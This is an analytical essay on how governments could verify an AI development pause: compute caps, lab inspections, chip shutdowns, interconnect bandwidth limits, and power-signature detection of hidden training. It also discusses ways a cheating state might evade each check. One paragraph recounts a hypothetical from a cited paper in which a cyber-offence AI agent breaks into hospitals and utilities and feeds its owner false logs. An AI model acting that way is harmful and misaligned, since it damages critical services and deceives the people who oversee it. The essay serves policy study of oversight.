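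However, a limit set as a share of a company's computing rises as the company adds chips. Going from 66% to 20% cuts research computing by a factor of 3.3, so a company that more than tripled its stock of chips could do as much research as before without breaking any rule. The online essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total computing that a company spends on internal research, in place of a six-month halt to training runs. This cap would not grow with the company, but it would restrict the largest developers most, so they would probably resist it.

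Neither kind of limit on the total would amount to a training pause. A company with 100,000 H100s could keep to the 20% share and still put 20,000 chips on a single run. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 250 times the draft treaty's cap. To stop large runs and also slow the search for better algorithms, a government would need to limit both the size of each run and the total. It could use the same records to enforce both limits. As Lifland points out, requiring approval for large runs does little unless auditors know that a company has no computing outside their view.

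These records do not exist yet, so a government in a hurry might start with a cruder rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with the simplest option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. More selective rules would follow as people learned to run them. *AI 2040* has the same order, and in both, the inference-only rule gives auditors time to prepare for the more selective ones.

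### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a way to start sooner, arguing that governments need no new technology if they are willing to send people. Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, question employees and examine the hardware, but they could not change anything. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so they would mainly have to share existing records. AI agents could flag suspicious items in this material for a person to check.

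Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that could not be enforced by metering chips. For example, they could allow post-training meant to make a model resist manipulation but forbid post-training meant to make it a better programmer. They would check which skills the training data targets and test the model before and after training. If it had become safer without becoming much more capable, the company could use it. Inspectors could also handle a developer who submits a small "repair" every week, because they would see the combined effect on the model and could ask the engineers about their aims. AI Frontiers also suggests allowing narrow scientific models in fields such as medicine, and limiting how long AI agents may work without supervision.

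Small experiments are more of a problem. To stop AI systems from carrying out AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing and check what each one is for. This makes sense if the danger lies in large runs, but it is close to the wrong order for catching the discovery of better algorithms, because the experiments that matter may use very little computing. Inspectors would have to rely on work logs and messages to find them. A research programme of any size leaves traces there, but employees who knew that a rival government was reading would soon learn to write less down.

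The article compares the scheme with nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. The precedent shows that rivals will accept very intrusive inspections when they are frightened enough. But counting warheads is much simpler than judging research. One warhead over the treaty limit is proof of a violation, but an inspector who finds an odd experiment has to argue about its purpose with the people who designed it, and the host government may back them.

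Companies would also have to show their most valuable methods to a rival state. AI Frontiers replies that companies already fail to protect these methods, since employees change jobs and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break in. That is probably true of many individual secrets, but regular access to everything would pass them on faster and more completely than spying does. This is a particular risk during a pause, because each country would have the other's best algorithms if either decided to break the agreement. But if both countries know they are level, each has less reason to fear that the other is about to pull ahead.

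Whole-lab inspection covers only the companies that inspectors know about. To find hidden projects, the AI Frontiers article proposes, as most other plans do, auditing chip makers' production and sales, comparing the total with the chips that companies declare, and checking satellite images and electricity use. Governments could start sending inspectors as soon as they agreed to, whereas the equipment for inference-only facilities may take one to two years to develop. The article predicts that inspections alone could support many years of delay, during which engineers could build better tools. This seems optimistic, since the companies would have those years to learn what the inspectors overlook.

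### Preparing for more than one rule

On December 1, 2026, Lui warned against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she does not propose rushing into verifying training. She writes that inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause if inspectors could also account for undeclared computing. The technical methods she mentions include re-running a sample of the work and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. Verifying training instead would let some training continue.

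Her warning matters because, as she notes, specialists have been shifting their interest towards inference-only checks. If engineers build only these checks, a government that later wants to permit a medical model or a safety experiment will have no way to verify it. The government would have to either refuse useful work or take the developer's word for it.

Inference is also hard to control. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of finished models. Fifteen rely on technology already used in commercial products. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and fine-tuning could remove a model's built-in safeguards. A treaty between the United States and China would have to deal with such states. This weakens the view that governments can settle for inference-only checks because they are easy.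 It does not favour training checks, though, since the same states would try just as hard to defeat those.

A government could limit the risk by keeping permitted training out of the large facilities. For example, it could allow training at one research site with 1,000 H100s and keep the large data centres for inference, without the fast links that large training runs need. At 40% utilisation, the site would take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would give inspectors time to follow a run and stop it. In a year it could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a dozen runs at the cap or some 1,260 runs of 10^22. A facility with 100,000 chips could do a hundred times as many. Limiting the number of chips would therefore limit total training compute without anyone having to sort jobs by purpose. Researchers could still discover a better algorithm in 1,260 experiments, so the site would need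 inspectors who understand the research, but they would have only one building to watch.

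## The case for switching the chips off

Even a single research site needs inspectors who can judge research. If the chips are off, inspectors only have to confirm that nothing is running. People favour switching the chips off because of three worries. The first is that nobody can yet reliably check what working chips are doing. The second is that a country with working chips could quit the agreement and train a dangerous model before anyone reacted. The third, held by some people, is that the strongest existing models are too dangerous to run. Switching the chips off is a good answer to the first worry, but the second calls for destroying the chips and the third for withdrawing the models.

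### Off until someone can check

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would switch off only the chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, but today that would be most chips. David (in Somerville) expects governments to rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools are ready.

Checking live work takes a lot of equipment. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines devices that copy network traffic, a secure environment that both countries can rely on to analyse it, repeated calculations and physical monitoring. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a workshop in May 2026. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), they kept returning to the problem of making the methods work under real-world constraints. Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author, acknowledges in the talk *What Would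 it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

Keeping chips off by default puts the burden of proof on their owner. American meat plants already work this way, since they may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site. If chips could run by default, an inspector with doubts would have to prove a violation to stop them, and a facility with 100,000 H100s can exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Keeping chips off by default would be too strict only if inspectors demanded certainty, which no tool will provide.

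Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body decide how much assurance is enough. A country that insisted on a very high standard could keep its rival's data centres switched off for years.

### How quickly a country could break out

Breakout time is how long a country would need to build a dangerous AI system after openly abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues raise it as an objection to their own plan. If working chips exist, a country might build such a system before others could stop it. If governments had decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

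At 40% utilisation, a country with a million H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, which supports the objection. But switching the chips off would not help much, because the country could reconnect and test them in perhaps a few weeks. Chips in storage would probably also outlast chips in constant use. Anyone whose main concern is breakout should therefore want governments to dismantle the chips.

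Inspectors could verify that chips had been destroyed. Under the draft treaty, owners may destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods, and the treaty's technical body receives a certificate for each destruction. Broken chips count as working ones until they are destroyed, so that nobody can write off a chip and keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent: countries declared 97 production facilities under it and have verifiably destroyed most of them. But replacing the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would cost over $600 billion at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100.

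Scher and colleagues reply that a general shutdown is unnecessary. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would stop rogue states even if the chips remain. They also propose ways to gain time. Inspectors might be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, governments could cap chip production, and the treaty's executive council could disable chips remotely. Concentrating the chips in a few places would also make them easier to disable by force. The AI Futures Project goes further and recommends "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence.

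This reply is convincing for small countries, which the United States and China could stop together. It is much less convincing if one of those two quits, since the other would have to act within days against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that they may not have found the best balance between benefits and drawbacks.

### Withdrawing the strongest models

Governments could also lengthen breakout time by removing the models that a violator would start from. A September 2026 proposal takes this approach, following the logic of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It would require a gap of at least two to three years between the permitted models and AI that could either improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack. The target is that high because nobody can estimate the gap well, and an estimated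 three years might turn out to be one.

The author believes AI companies are only one to two years from fully automated AI research, so freezing models at their present level would leave too little time. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, and run only weaker models. If someone later leaked a more efficient algorithm, governments might have to destroy the strongest remaining model too. They could instead allow a stronger model but fewer chips, since both affect how fast a violator could advance.

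Strong models may also be dangerous without any further training. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized company that adapts a licensed frontier model for cyber operations. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds its owner false logs. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to the agent fast enough. If this is right, governments should withdraw dangerous models in advance rather than count on being able to shut them down in an emergency.

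In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models were obviously capable enough for running them to advance superintelligence much. They warned that this would change, and that inspectors would find it far harder to rule out dangerous inference than to detect the training of a new model. The September proposal is based on the view that this change has already begun.

Inspectors who can enforce a list of approved models can withdraw a model by removing it from the list, without switching off every chip. Destroying the model is harder, because they can watch a company wipe its drives but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. A stolen copy would not need a large data centre. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The draft treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.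 Such a cluster could serve only a few users, but that might be enough for a spy agency.

Open-weight models are a further problem. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them, and the best ones are only months behind the leading closed models. Destroying the closed models would so set a violator back by only months, well short of the two to three years the September proposal aims for. Governments could get much of the same benefit by keeping withdrawn weights in sealed storage, where safety researchers might still study them under supervision.

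### How to confirm that chips are off

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers and cooling. A facility with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts at full load. With the chips off, it needs power only for things like lighting and security, which might come to one megawatt.

Suppose someone secretly runs 5,000 of the chips, which draw about 7 megawatts. That is 5% of the load in a busy facility, where it would look like ordinary work, but in a facility whose chips are meant to be off, it would multiply the power draw by eight. Even if the cheat could hide a megawatt, that would power only about 700 chips, which would take 41 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Because any large draw is a violation when the chips are meant to be off, inspectors do not need to know what the chips are calculating.

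Inspectors would need meters on the cables that feed the racks, because a meter on the grid connection can read zero while the data centre is still running. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Inspectors would also have to disconnect the generators and batteries.

Seals and cameras would monitor the halls between visits. An inspector could open a hall's main power switch and fix a seal on it that breaks if anyone closes the switch. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. Sealing every eight-chip server in the world would take about 2.5 million seals, but if the chips were in halls of 10,000, sealing each hall's power supply would take only about 2,000.

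Training leaves no mark on a chip, but inspectors can see that a seal has been broken even if they arrive a week later. By then, a large facility could have finished a prohibited training run. Seals that send an alarm when they break would eliminate most of the delay in detection.

The owner might also move chips out of a shut-down facility and run them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before any transfer. Inspectors would have to count the chips against that register. These checks would not reveal chips that an owner never declared. Intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. A shutdown therefore makes declared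 facilities much easier to inspect, but hidden ones remain about as hard to find as before.

### What people would lose

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them would lose services they rely on at work. A hospital that uses a small model to read scans could perhaps keep it on an exempt cluster of up to 16 H100s, but one that buys the same service from a cloud company would lose it unless governments had arranged a replacement.

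Switching the chips off would also weaken software security, because companies use AI models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Criminals and spies could still run downloaded models on any chips that governments had failed to track, while most defenders would have nothing comparable.

These losses would create pressure to end the pause early, adding to the pressure from companies that owe money on idle chips. Public worry about AI might not offset this pressure. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But the poll asked about the pace of development, and someone who wants slower progress may still object to losing a tool they use every day.

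The AI Futures Project compares its own plan with several alternatives, including Plan S, a complete and permanent pause. *Executive summary*, an online account of the project's scenario, argues that such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse political conditions, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely a covert project would be to succeed. Both objections apply to any long pause, but switching the chips off makes the first more serious because it gives many more people a reason to want the pause to end. It would also remove an incentive that Scher and colleagues count on, which is that countries that join can keep using their chips under supervision.

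### Shutting down first and reopening in stages

Governments could accept these losses for a limited time, switching off the large facilities when the agreement began and reopening each one when it passed its checks. Most chips might stay off for the one to two years that the monitoring technology needs. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the AI Futures Project's plan, says the two countries would also move their chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could visit. Building better protection into the chips themselves could take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years.

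The largest facilities should close first, because they could complete a prohibited run soonest. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar order for declaring chips, with facilities above 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that staging gives countries more opportunity to hide chips. Governments would also need legal powers in place beforehand. Colgan and colleagues expect that if a company refused to cooperate, the United States would realistically have to go through the courts to force a shutdown.

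Reopening could begin with the services people would miss most. In Dean and Larsen's example of an AI company under no limits, serving customers takes only 19% of its computing. Such a company could restore its whole public service with about a fifth of its chips and leave the rest under seal. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 20,000 would run. If the owner diverted all 20,000 to training, they would take 35 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with seven hours for the full 100,000. Inspectors could also check that the site's total power never exceeds about 28 megawatts.

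Inspectors would still have to establish what those 20,000 chips were doing, so even a partial reopening would have to wait for reliable checks on inference. Training would follow later, as in *AI 2040*. The United States and China would probably insist on reopening similar amounts of computing at the same time, since neither would want to keep its chips off while the other resumed work. The slower country could then delay both, and both governments would have a reason to approve facilities before the checks were good enough.

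## Can slower links between chips rule out large training runs?

The owner of a site that reopened with 20,000 running chips would have to assure other countries that the chips were not training models. The owner could make a large training run so slow that nobody would attempt it by arranging the chips in pods, which are small groups with fast links inside and slow links to everything outside. Each pod should be large enough to serve customers but too small to train a dangerous model, and the slow links should make it impractical to combine pods for a larger run. Inspectors would then check the cables rather than monitor what the chips compute.

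Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build chips in such fixed sets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted the idea to existing chips, whose owners would only have to change the network equipment. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty allows such limits, say that slow cables permit inference and prevent training, with the important qualification "using the algorithms of 2025".

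### Why training needs more traffic

In a large training run, each pod usually holds its own copy of the model, and after every step the pods have to combine their gradients, which contain one number for each weight. During inference, only prompts and answers cross the pod's boundary.

Take a model with 10^12 weights and store each gradient in two bytes. Each pod must send about 2 terabytes per step and receive as much back. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes a second in each direction, so one exchange takes

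(2 × 10^12) ÷ (1.25 × 10^8) = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of that generation, on batches of up to 16 million tokens. At that batch size, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 940,000 steps, which would last about 475 years at 4.4 hours per step. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they make training less efficient.

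The same link could easily carry the traffic of a busy service. A service handling a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would use 4 megabytes a second, or about 3% of the link's capacity.

Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth that training and inference would need between pods of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B. To train at the speed Meta achieved, each pod would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes of gradients a second. A pod that only processed prompts would need 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

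### The 2026 experiments

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), with MIRI's Aaron Scher supervising. They used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The chips inside a machine could exchange about 32 gigabytes a second, and 100-gigabit Ethernet connected the machines. A small program on each machine recorded the traffic.

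| Workload | Model | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-weight Mixtral | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Answering in text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second |
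| Generating short videos | Wan2.2 | Below 1 megabyte a second, with long gaps |

The low-communication run used a method called DiLoCo. Each of the two machines trained its own copy of the model for 500 steps before they averaged their changes. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the spikes in traffic were still clearly distinguishable from inference traffic.

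Based on these readings, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose an alarm at 1 megabyte a second and another if a machine transfers more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. They also conclude that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep a prohibited run from finishing in a reasonable time. However, they did not repeat the workloads at a range of speeds, and they report no measured slowdown for training or inference.

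Their traffic figures allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. The ordinary run needed about an hour and a half to move its 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second. Under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, it would need 116 days, 2,000 times as long. The DiLoCo run could move its 100 gigabytes under the cap in 28 hours, about 20 times as long as the ordinary run took without it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a slowdown of 100 times as an example of a prohibitive one, so on this estimate the cap alone would not be enough to stop DiLoCo from training a model this small. The hourly alarm would help, since a run that filled the link would transfer 3.6 gigabytes an hour. The text service used about 1% of the cap and would probably not slow down at all.

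Image generation is less certain to stay within the limits. It came within a third of the cap while producing only one image every two seconds, and a commercial service would produce far more. Its bursts would also set off the hourly alarm if they ran together.

The experiment also favoured inference because Llama 2 70B ran on a single machine and so had little need for the link. Large services often spread one model over dozens of chips in several machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this limitation, and they left reinforcement learning and scientific simulation for later work.

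### How low to set the cap

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a design that would allow much more traffic. The startup has not yet built it. Each pod would be a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which are newer and faster than H100s. The traffic limits in the three proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Proposal | Cap in each direction | Time to send 2 terabytes | Tokens a second at four bytes each |
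|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 megabit a second per 128 H100s | 185 days | 31,000 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte a second per two-chip machine | 23 days | 250,000 |
| Lucid Computing | 1 gigabit a second per 72 GB200s | 4.4 hours | 31 million |

Much of the difference comes from what each proposal expects customers to send. Scher and Thiergart assumed H100s that handle only text, packed into about two bytes per token. Lucid Computing estimates its rack could read up to 450,000 tokens a second, which would take 5 to 6 megabytes a second including web formatting and encryption. If many requests contained images, the rack might need 30 to 60 megabytes a second. A cap of 1 megabit a second, or 0.125 megabytes, would leave most of the rack idle.

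Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators could divide the work, with many pods handling only text under a tight bandwidth cap and a few handling images under closer supervision. Inspectors could also set separate caps for data entering and leaving a pod, because a model processes text much faster than it generates it.

Any of these caps would make loading a model slow. At 1 megabit a second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to reach the chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let a pod use its fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheat might use that opening to combine gradients, but at Meta's training pace a pod would complete about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 that DiLoCo's designers tested. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer arrangement, in which a server that inspectors trust checks the weights before passing them into the pod.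 The pod's outgoing link could stay slow throughout, since loading only requires incoming traffic.

### Keeping the limits in place

The monitoring program in the 2026 experiments ran on the same machines it was monitoring, so an owner could make it report false figures. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it would miss short bursts between readings. A hard limit in separate equipment avoids both problems.

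According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, engineers at Amodo Design have built a prototype bandwidth limiter that caps the bandwidth of each server tray, the drawer in a rack that holds a few chips. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs), which Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes as programmable network processors with their own memory. The limit therefore need not depend on the server's software. But the owner still physically holds the DPU, so inspectors would have to control its program and make sure no cable bypasses it.

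Limiting traffic is also less demanding than reading its content, because a limiter only has to count bytes and hold back the excess. Some checks on declared inference require reading the content. When Amodo tried to fingerprint all the data on a 400-gigabit link with a DPU's built-in encryption hardware, the DPU processed only about 162 gigabits a second.

Inspectors would need a complete plan of the cabling, because one forgotten 400-gigabit-per-second cable could carry the 2-terabyte update in 40 seconds. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* distinguishes the front-end network that feeds a facility, the "scale-up" links that join chips into one computing resource, and the "scale-out" network between racks. Inspectors could leave the scale-up links inside a pod alone, but they would have to slow every other route.

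Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch between the slow and fast speeds, whose position a camera can see. Inspectors would make random visits to check for changed cables. They would also monitor the supply of network equipment, since a cable approved as slow might have been altered to run faster. None of this requires access to the owner's code, model weights or customer data, and all the traffic can stay encrypted. Lucid Computing adds that each side could build its own limiter. All traffic would pass through both, so neither side could loosen the cap by tampering with its own device.

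Hidden links are harder to rule out. Scher and Thiergart warn that a covert radio as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits a second, could let a pod join a distributed training run. A tighter official cap makes such a link more valuable. Under a cap of 1 megabit a second, the radio would give the pod about 500 times its permitted bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing would also open the machines at the start to look for undeclared wireless parts. Hidden links are also a problem for devices that copy network traffic for inspectors. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that these devices work only if they intercept almost all communication.

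Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years, and they expect it to be cheap because it needs only small changes to existing products. For the same reason, the limits are easy to reverse. A government that left the agreement could switch the fast links back on, so slow links add almost nothing to breakout time unless inspectors also remove the fast equipment.

### What a single pod can train

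Slow links between pods don't slow training inside a single pod. This matters because a pod needs many chips to have enough memory for the largest models. Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Fable has six trillion weights, which would take up 6 terabytes at one byte each. Its 72-chip rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model and leave room for customers' requests. The table shows how long one pod would take to train a model if the pod ran at 40% of its maximum speed, with the H100s calculating at 16-bit precision and the GB200s at 8-bit.

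| Training total (FLOP) | 128 H100s | 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 23 days | 4 days |
| 10^24 | 7 months | 40 days |
| 5 × 10^24 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 310 years | 55 years |

A single modern rack could therefore exceed the draft treaty's cap on new models in 40 days and its cap on further training of existing models in four days. A facility with 100,000 GB200s would have almost 1,400 such racks, each able to do this alone. Interconnect limits are a reasonable way to stop a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but they cannot enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP on hardware this fast. Lucid Computing accepts that its design cannot prevent training within one pod, and would leave that problem to a later system that re-runs samples of the work.

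Memory also limits the size of the model the rack could train. Training takes roughly six to ten times as much memory as inference on the same model. At eight bytes per weight, a low estimate for training, the rack could train a model with at most 1.7 trillion weights, and fewer once intermediate results take up space. It could not train a replacement for the six-trillion-weight model it serves, but a trillion-weight model is still large.

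Inspectors could insist on smaller pods, but companies will want larger ones. Some services read the prompt on one group of chips and write the answer on another, so they must move the key-value cache, the model's working record of the prompt, between the two. For Llama 3 70B this cache takes up about 330 kilobytes per token, compared with four bytes for the text. The cache for a 10,000-token prompt is 3.3 gigabytes and would take 26 seconds to cross a link of 1 gigabit per second, a delay few customers would accept. Companies also store caches for reuse, and NVIDIA offers pod-level storage for this. Operators could keep all of this inside a pod, but they would then have a good commercial reason to ask for more chips and storage in each one. Extra storage would also let a pod hold more of a model in training, so Lucid Computing proposes capping it and requiring owners to declare it.

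Lucid Computing's design would require further changes to how services run. If a model needs to search the web or run a program, software outside the pod would have to do this and return the result as a new request. The company expects only modest re-engineering for ordinary text services but much more disruption for researchers who work on the chips interactively.

### Splitting a large model across pods

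A cheat could train a model too large for one pod by splitting its layers across several, with each pod passing its intermediate results to the next. This takes far less bandwidth than exchanging all the gradients, but far more than sending text. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token between layers as 16,384 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes at two bytes each.

Scher and Thiergart's cap looks strong here. They imagine an operator who claims to use 128 pods for inference but secretly trains a very deep model on them, designed to have unusually small intermediate results. At 1 megabit a second, the chain of pods could process 12.5 tokens a second. Even if the operator could cut the data sent by a factor of 100, the rate would be 1,250 tokens a second, compared with about 2.6 million tokens a second when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

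Lucid Computing's cap is a thousand times looser, so its design needs another obstacle to training. A router would send each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods could receive nothing any other way. A pod holding one part of the model could not reliably reach the pod holding the next part, and would waste most of the available bandwidth sending data to the wrong pods. The company calculates that training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the estimated size of Fable, would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. At roughly that penalty, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 720,000 chips for about four years.

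These figures come from an analysis that Lucid Computing generated with Claude, and nobody has tested them on hardware. They also depend on how inspectors set up the routers. If the owner could choose which pods sit behind which router, it could group all the pods that hold the same part of the model, and the penalty might fall to about 25. Lucid Computing would therefore have auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

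### Training with less communication

Some researchers want to train models on chips scattered across the internet, where links are slow. They have cut the traffic mainly by letting copies of the model train separately for longer and by compressing what the copies send each other. The loss in quality has been small in the models they tried. According to Scher and Thiergart, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training, while a model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse with 125 steps between exchanges.

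Lucid Computing says the largest public DiLoCo-type runs trained models with about 10 billion weights. In the 2024 run it cites, the chips worked at 36% to 41% of their maximum speed, close to the 38% to 43% that Meta achieved in a single large cluster. Larger runs have probably followed, so 10 billion is best read as a minimum.

Scher and Thiergart assume that someone breaking the rules could cut the traffic between pods 10,000-fold. This figure is a guess, because they multiplied savings from separate experiments. Each pod training Llama 3.1 405B would then need about 13 megabytes (roughly 100 megabits) a second, and training would need about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference, down from 1.5 million times. They set the limit at 1 megabit a second so that even this run would take about 100 times as long.

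Lucid Computing's cap of 1 gigabit a second is much less effective on the same assumption. Its rack is almost six times as fast as 128 H100s, so it would need about 75 megabytes a second to train at full speed, and the cap allows 125. The company replies that DiLoCo requires every pod to hold a full copy of the model in training, which is impossible with 60 trillion weights. But Llama 3.1 405B would fit. Random routing would do little to prevent such training, because every pod needs the same update. If a hundred racks could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. Nobody has publicly demonstrated low-communication training near that scale, but the cap should not be relied on to prevent it.

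Fine-tuning needs even less traffic. Sending the 66-megabyte adapter for Llama 3 70B would take about half a second over a 1-gigabit-per-second link and about nine minutes at 1 megabit per second. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time on inference, which the caps permit by design. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that interconnect limits may not work against fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

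The draft treaty's research ban might slow the publication of better low-communication training methods, though a government planning to cheat could continue the work in secret. Scher and Thiergart think such methods are unlikely ever to need as little bandwidth as inference, but they expect that inspectors would have to change the bandwidth caps as the methods improve. Inspectors would have limited room to tighten them. On Lucid Computing's figures, a modern rack needs 5 to 6 megabytes a second for text alone and 30 to 60 for image-heavy work, already close to the 75 that low-communication training might use.

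## Can power measurements reveal hidden training?

Slow links cannot stop training inside a single pod, so inspectors would need a way to detect it there. They could measure electricity use, because chips draw power in a different pattern when they train a model than when they answer requests. An inspector can record this pattern, called a power signature, without access to the owner's code, weights or customer data. Researchers published four tests of the idea between June and November 2026. Three used real chips, with at most eight running at once, and the fourth simulated a whole data centre.

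### Why training shows in the power supply

In a large training run, the chips draw close to full power while they calculate gradients and far less while they exchange them. Every chip has to finish its share of a step before any can start the next, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while communicating. In most buildings, such swings average out because machines are busy at different times.

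This cycle repeats about once a second, and calculation typically takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect the power use of a service that answers customers to vary irregularly, because its software adds and removes requests at every step.

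A chip that trains alone doesn't wait for other chips, so its power swings are much smaller. It still has to update the model's weights, which never happens in inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update is the most distinctive feature of training. Memory speed limits the update, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the chip briefly draws less current. The dip also has a recognisable mix of frequencies.

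Training on a token also takes roughly three times as much energy as reading it, because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider this a constraint that no disguise can remove, because an operator can only shift the energy use around or train less. But inspectors can use this difference only if they know how many tokens the chips were supposed to process.

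A single reading of how hard a chip is working is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari measured how many operations an H100 performed for each byte it fetched from memory, in 286 set-ups that involved no training. In 101 of them, the figure fell within the range for training. Detectors therefore look at how the readings change over several seconds or minutes.

### Counters on the chip and sensors outside it

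Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large data centres. They made 1,404 recordings of training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining, totalling about 117 chip-hours. They built a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to label each 30-second stretch as training or not.

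The labels were correct 98.2% of the time. The detector caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Rahman and Tajdari also left each chip model out of the examples in turn and tested the detector on it. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% for every model. An inspectorate could therefore develop one detector and use it on several generations of Nvidia chips.

They also spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and then improving the detector. The detector caught every run that used a disguise it had examples of. When it had no examples of a disguise, it caught 92% of runs on average and 43% in the hardest case, which they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips in one machine, which is encouraging because large models need many chips.

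All of these results assume honest counters. The operator's own software reads them, and a government that runs the data centre could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed readings, and protection for the monitoring software. Such tamper-resistant readings and trusted monitoring firmware do not exist yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

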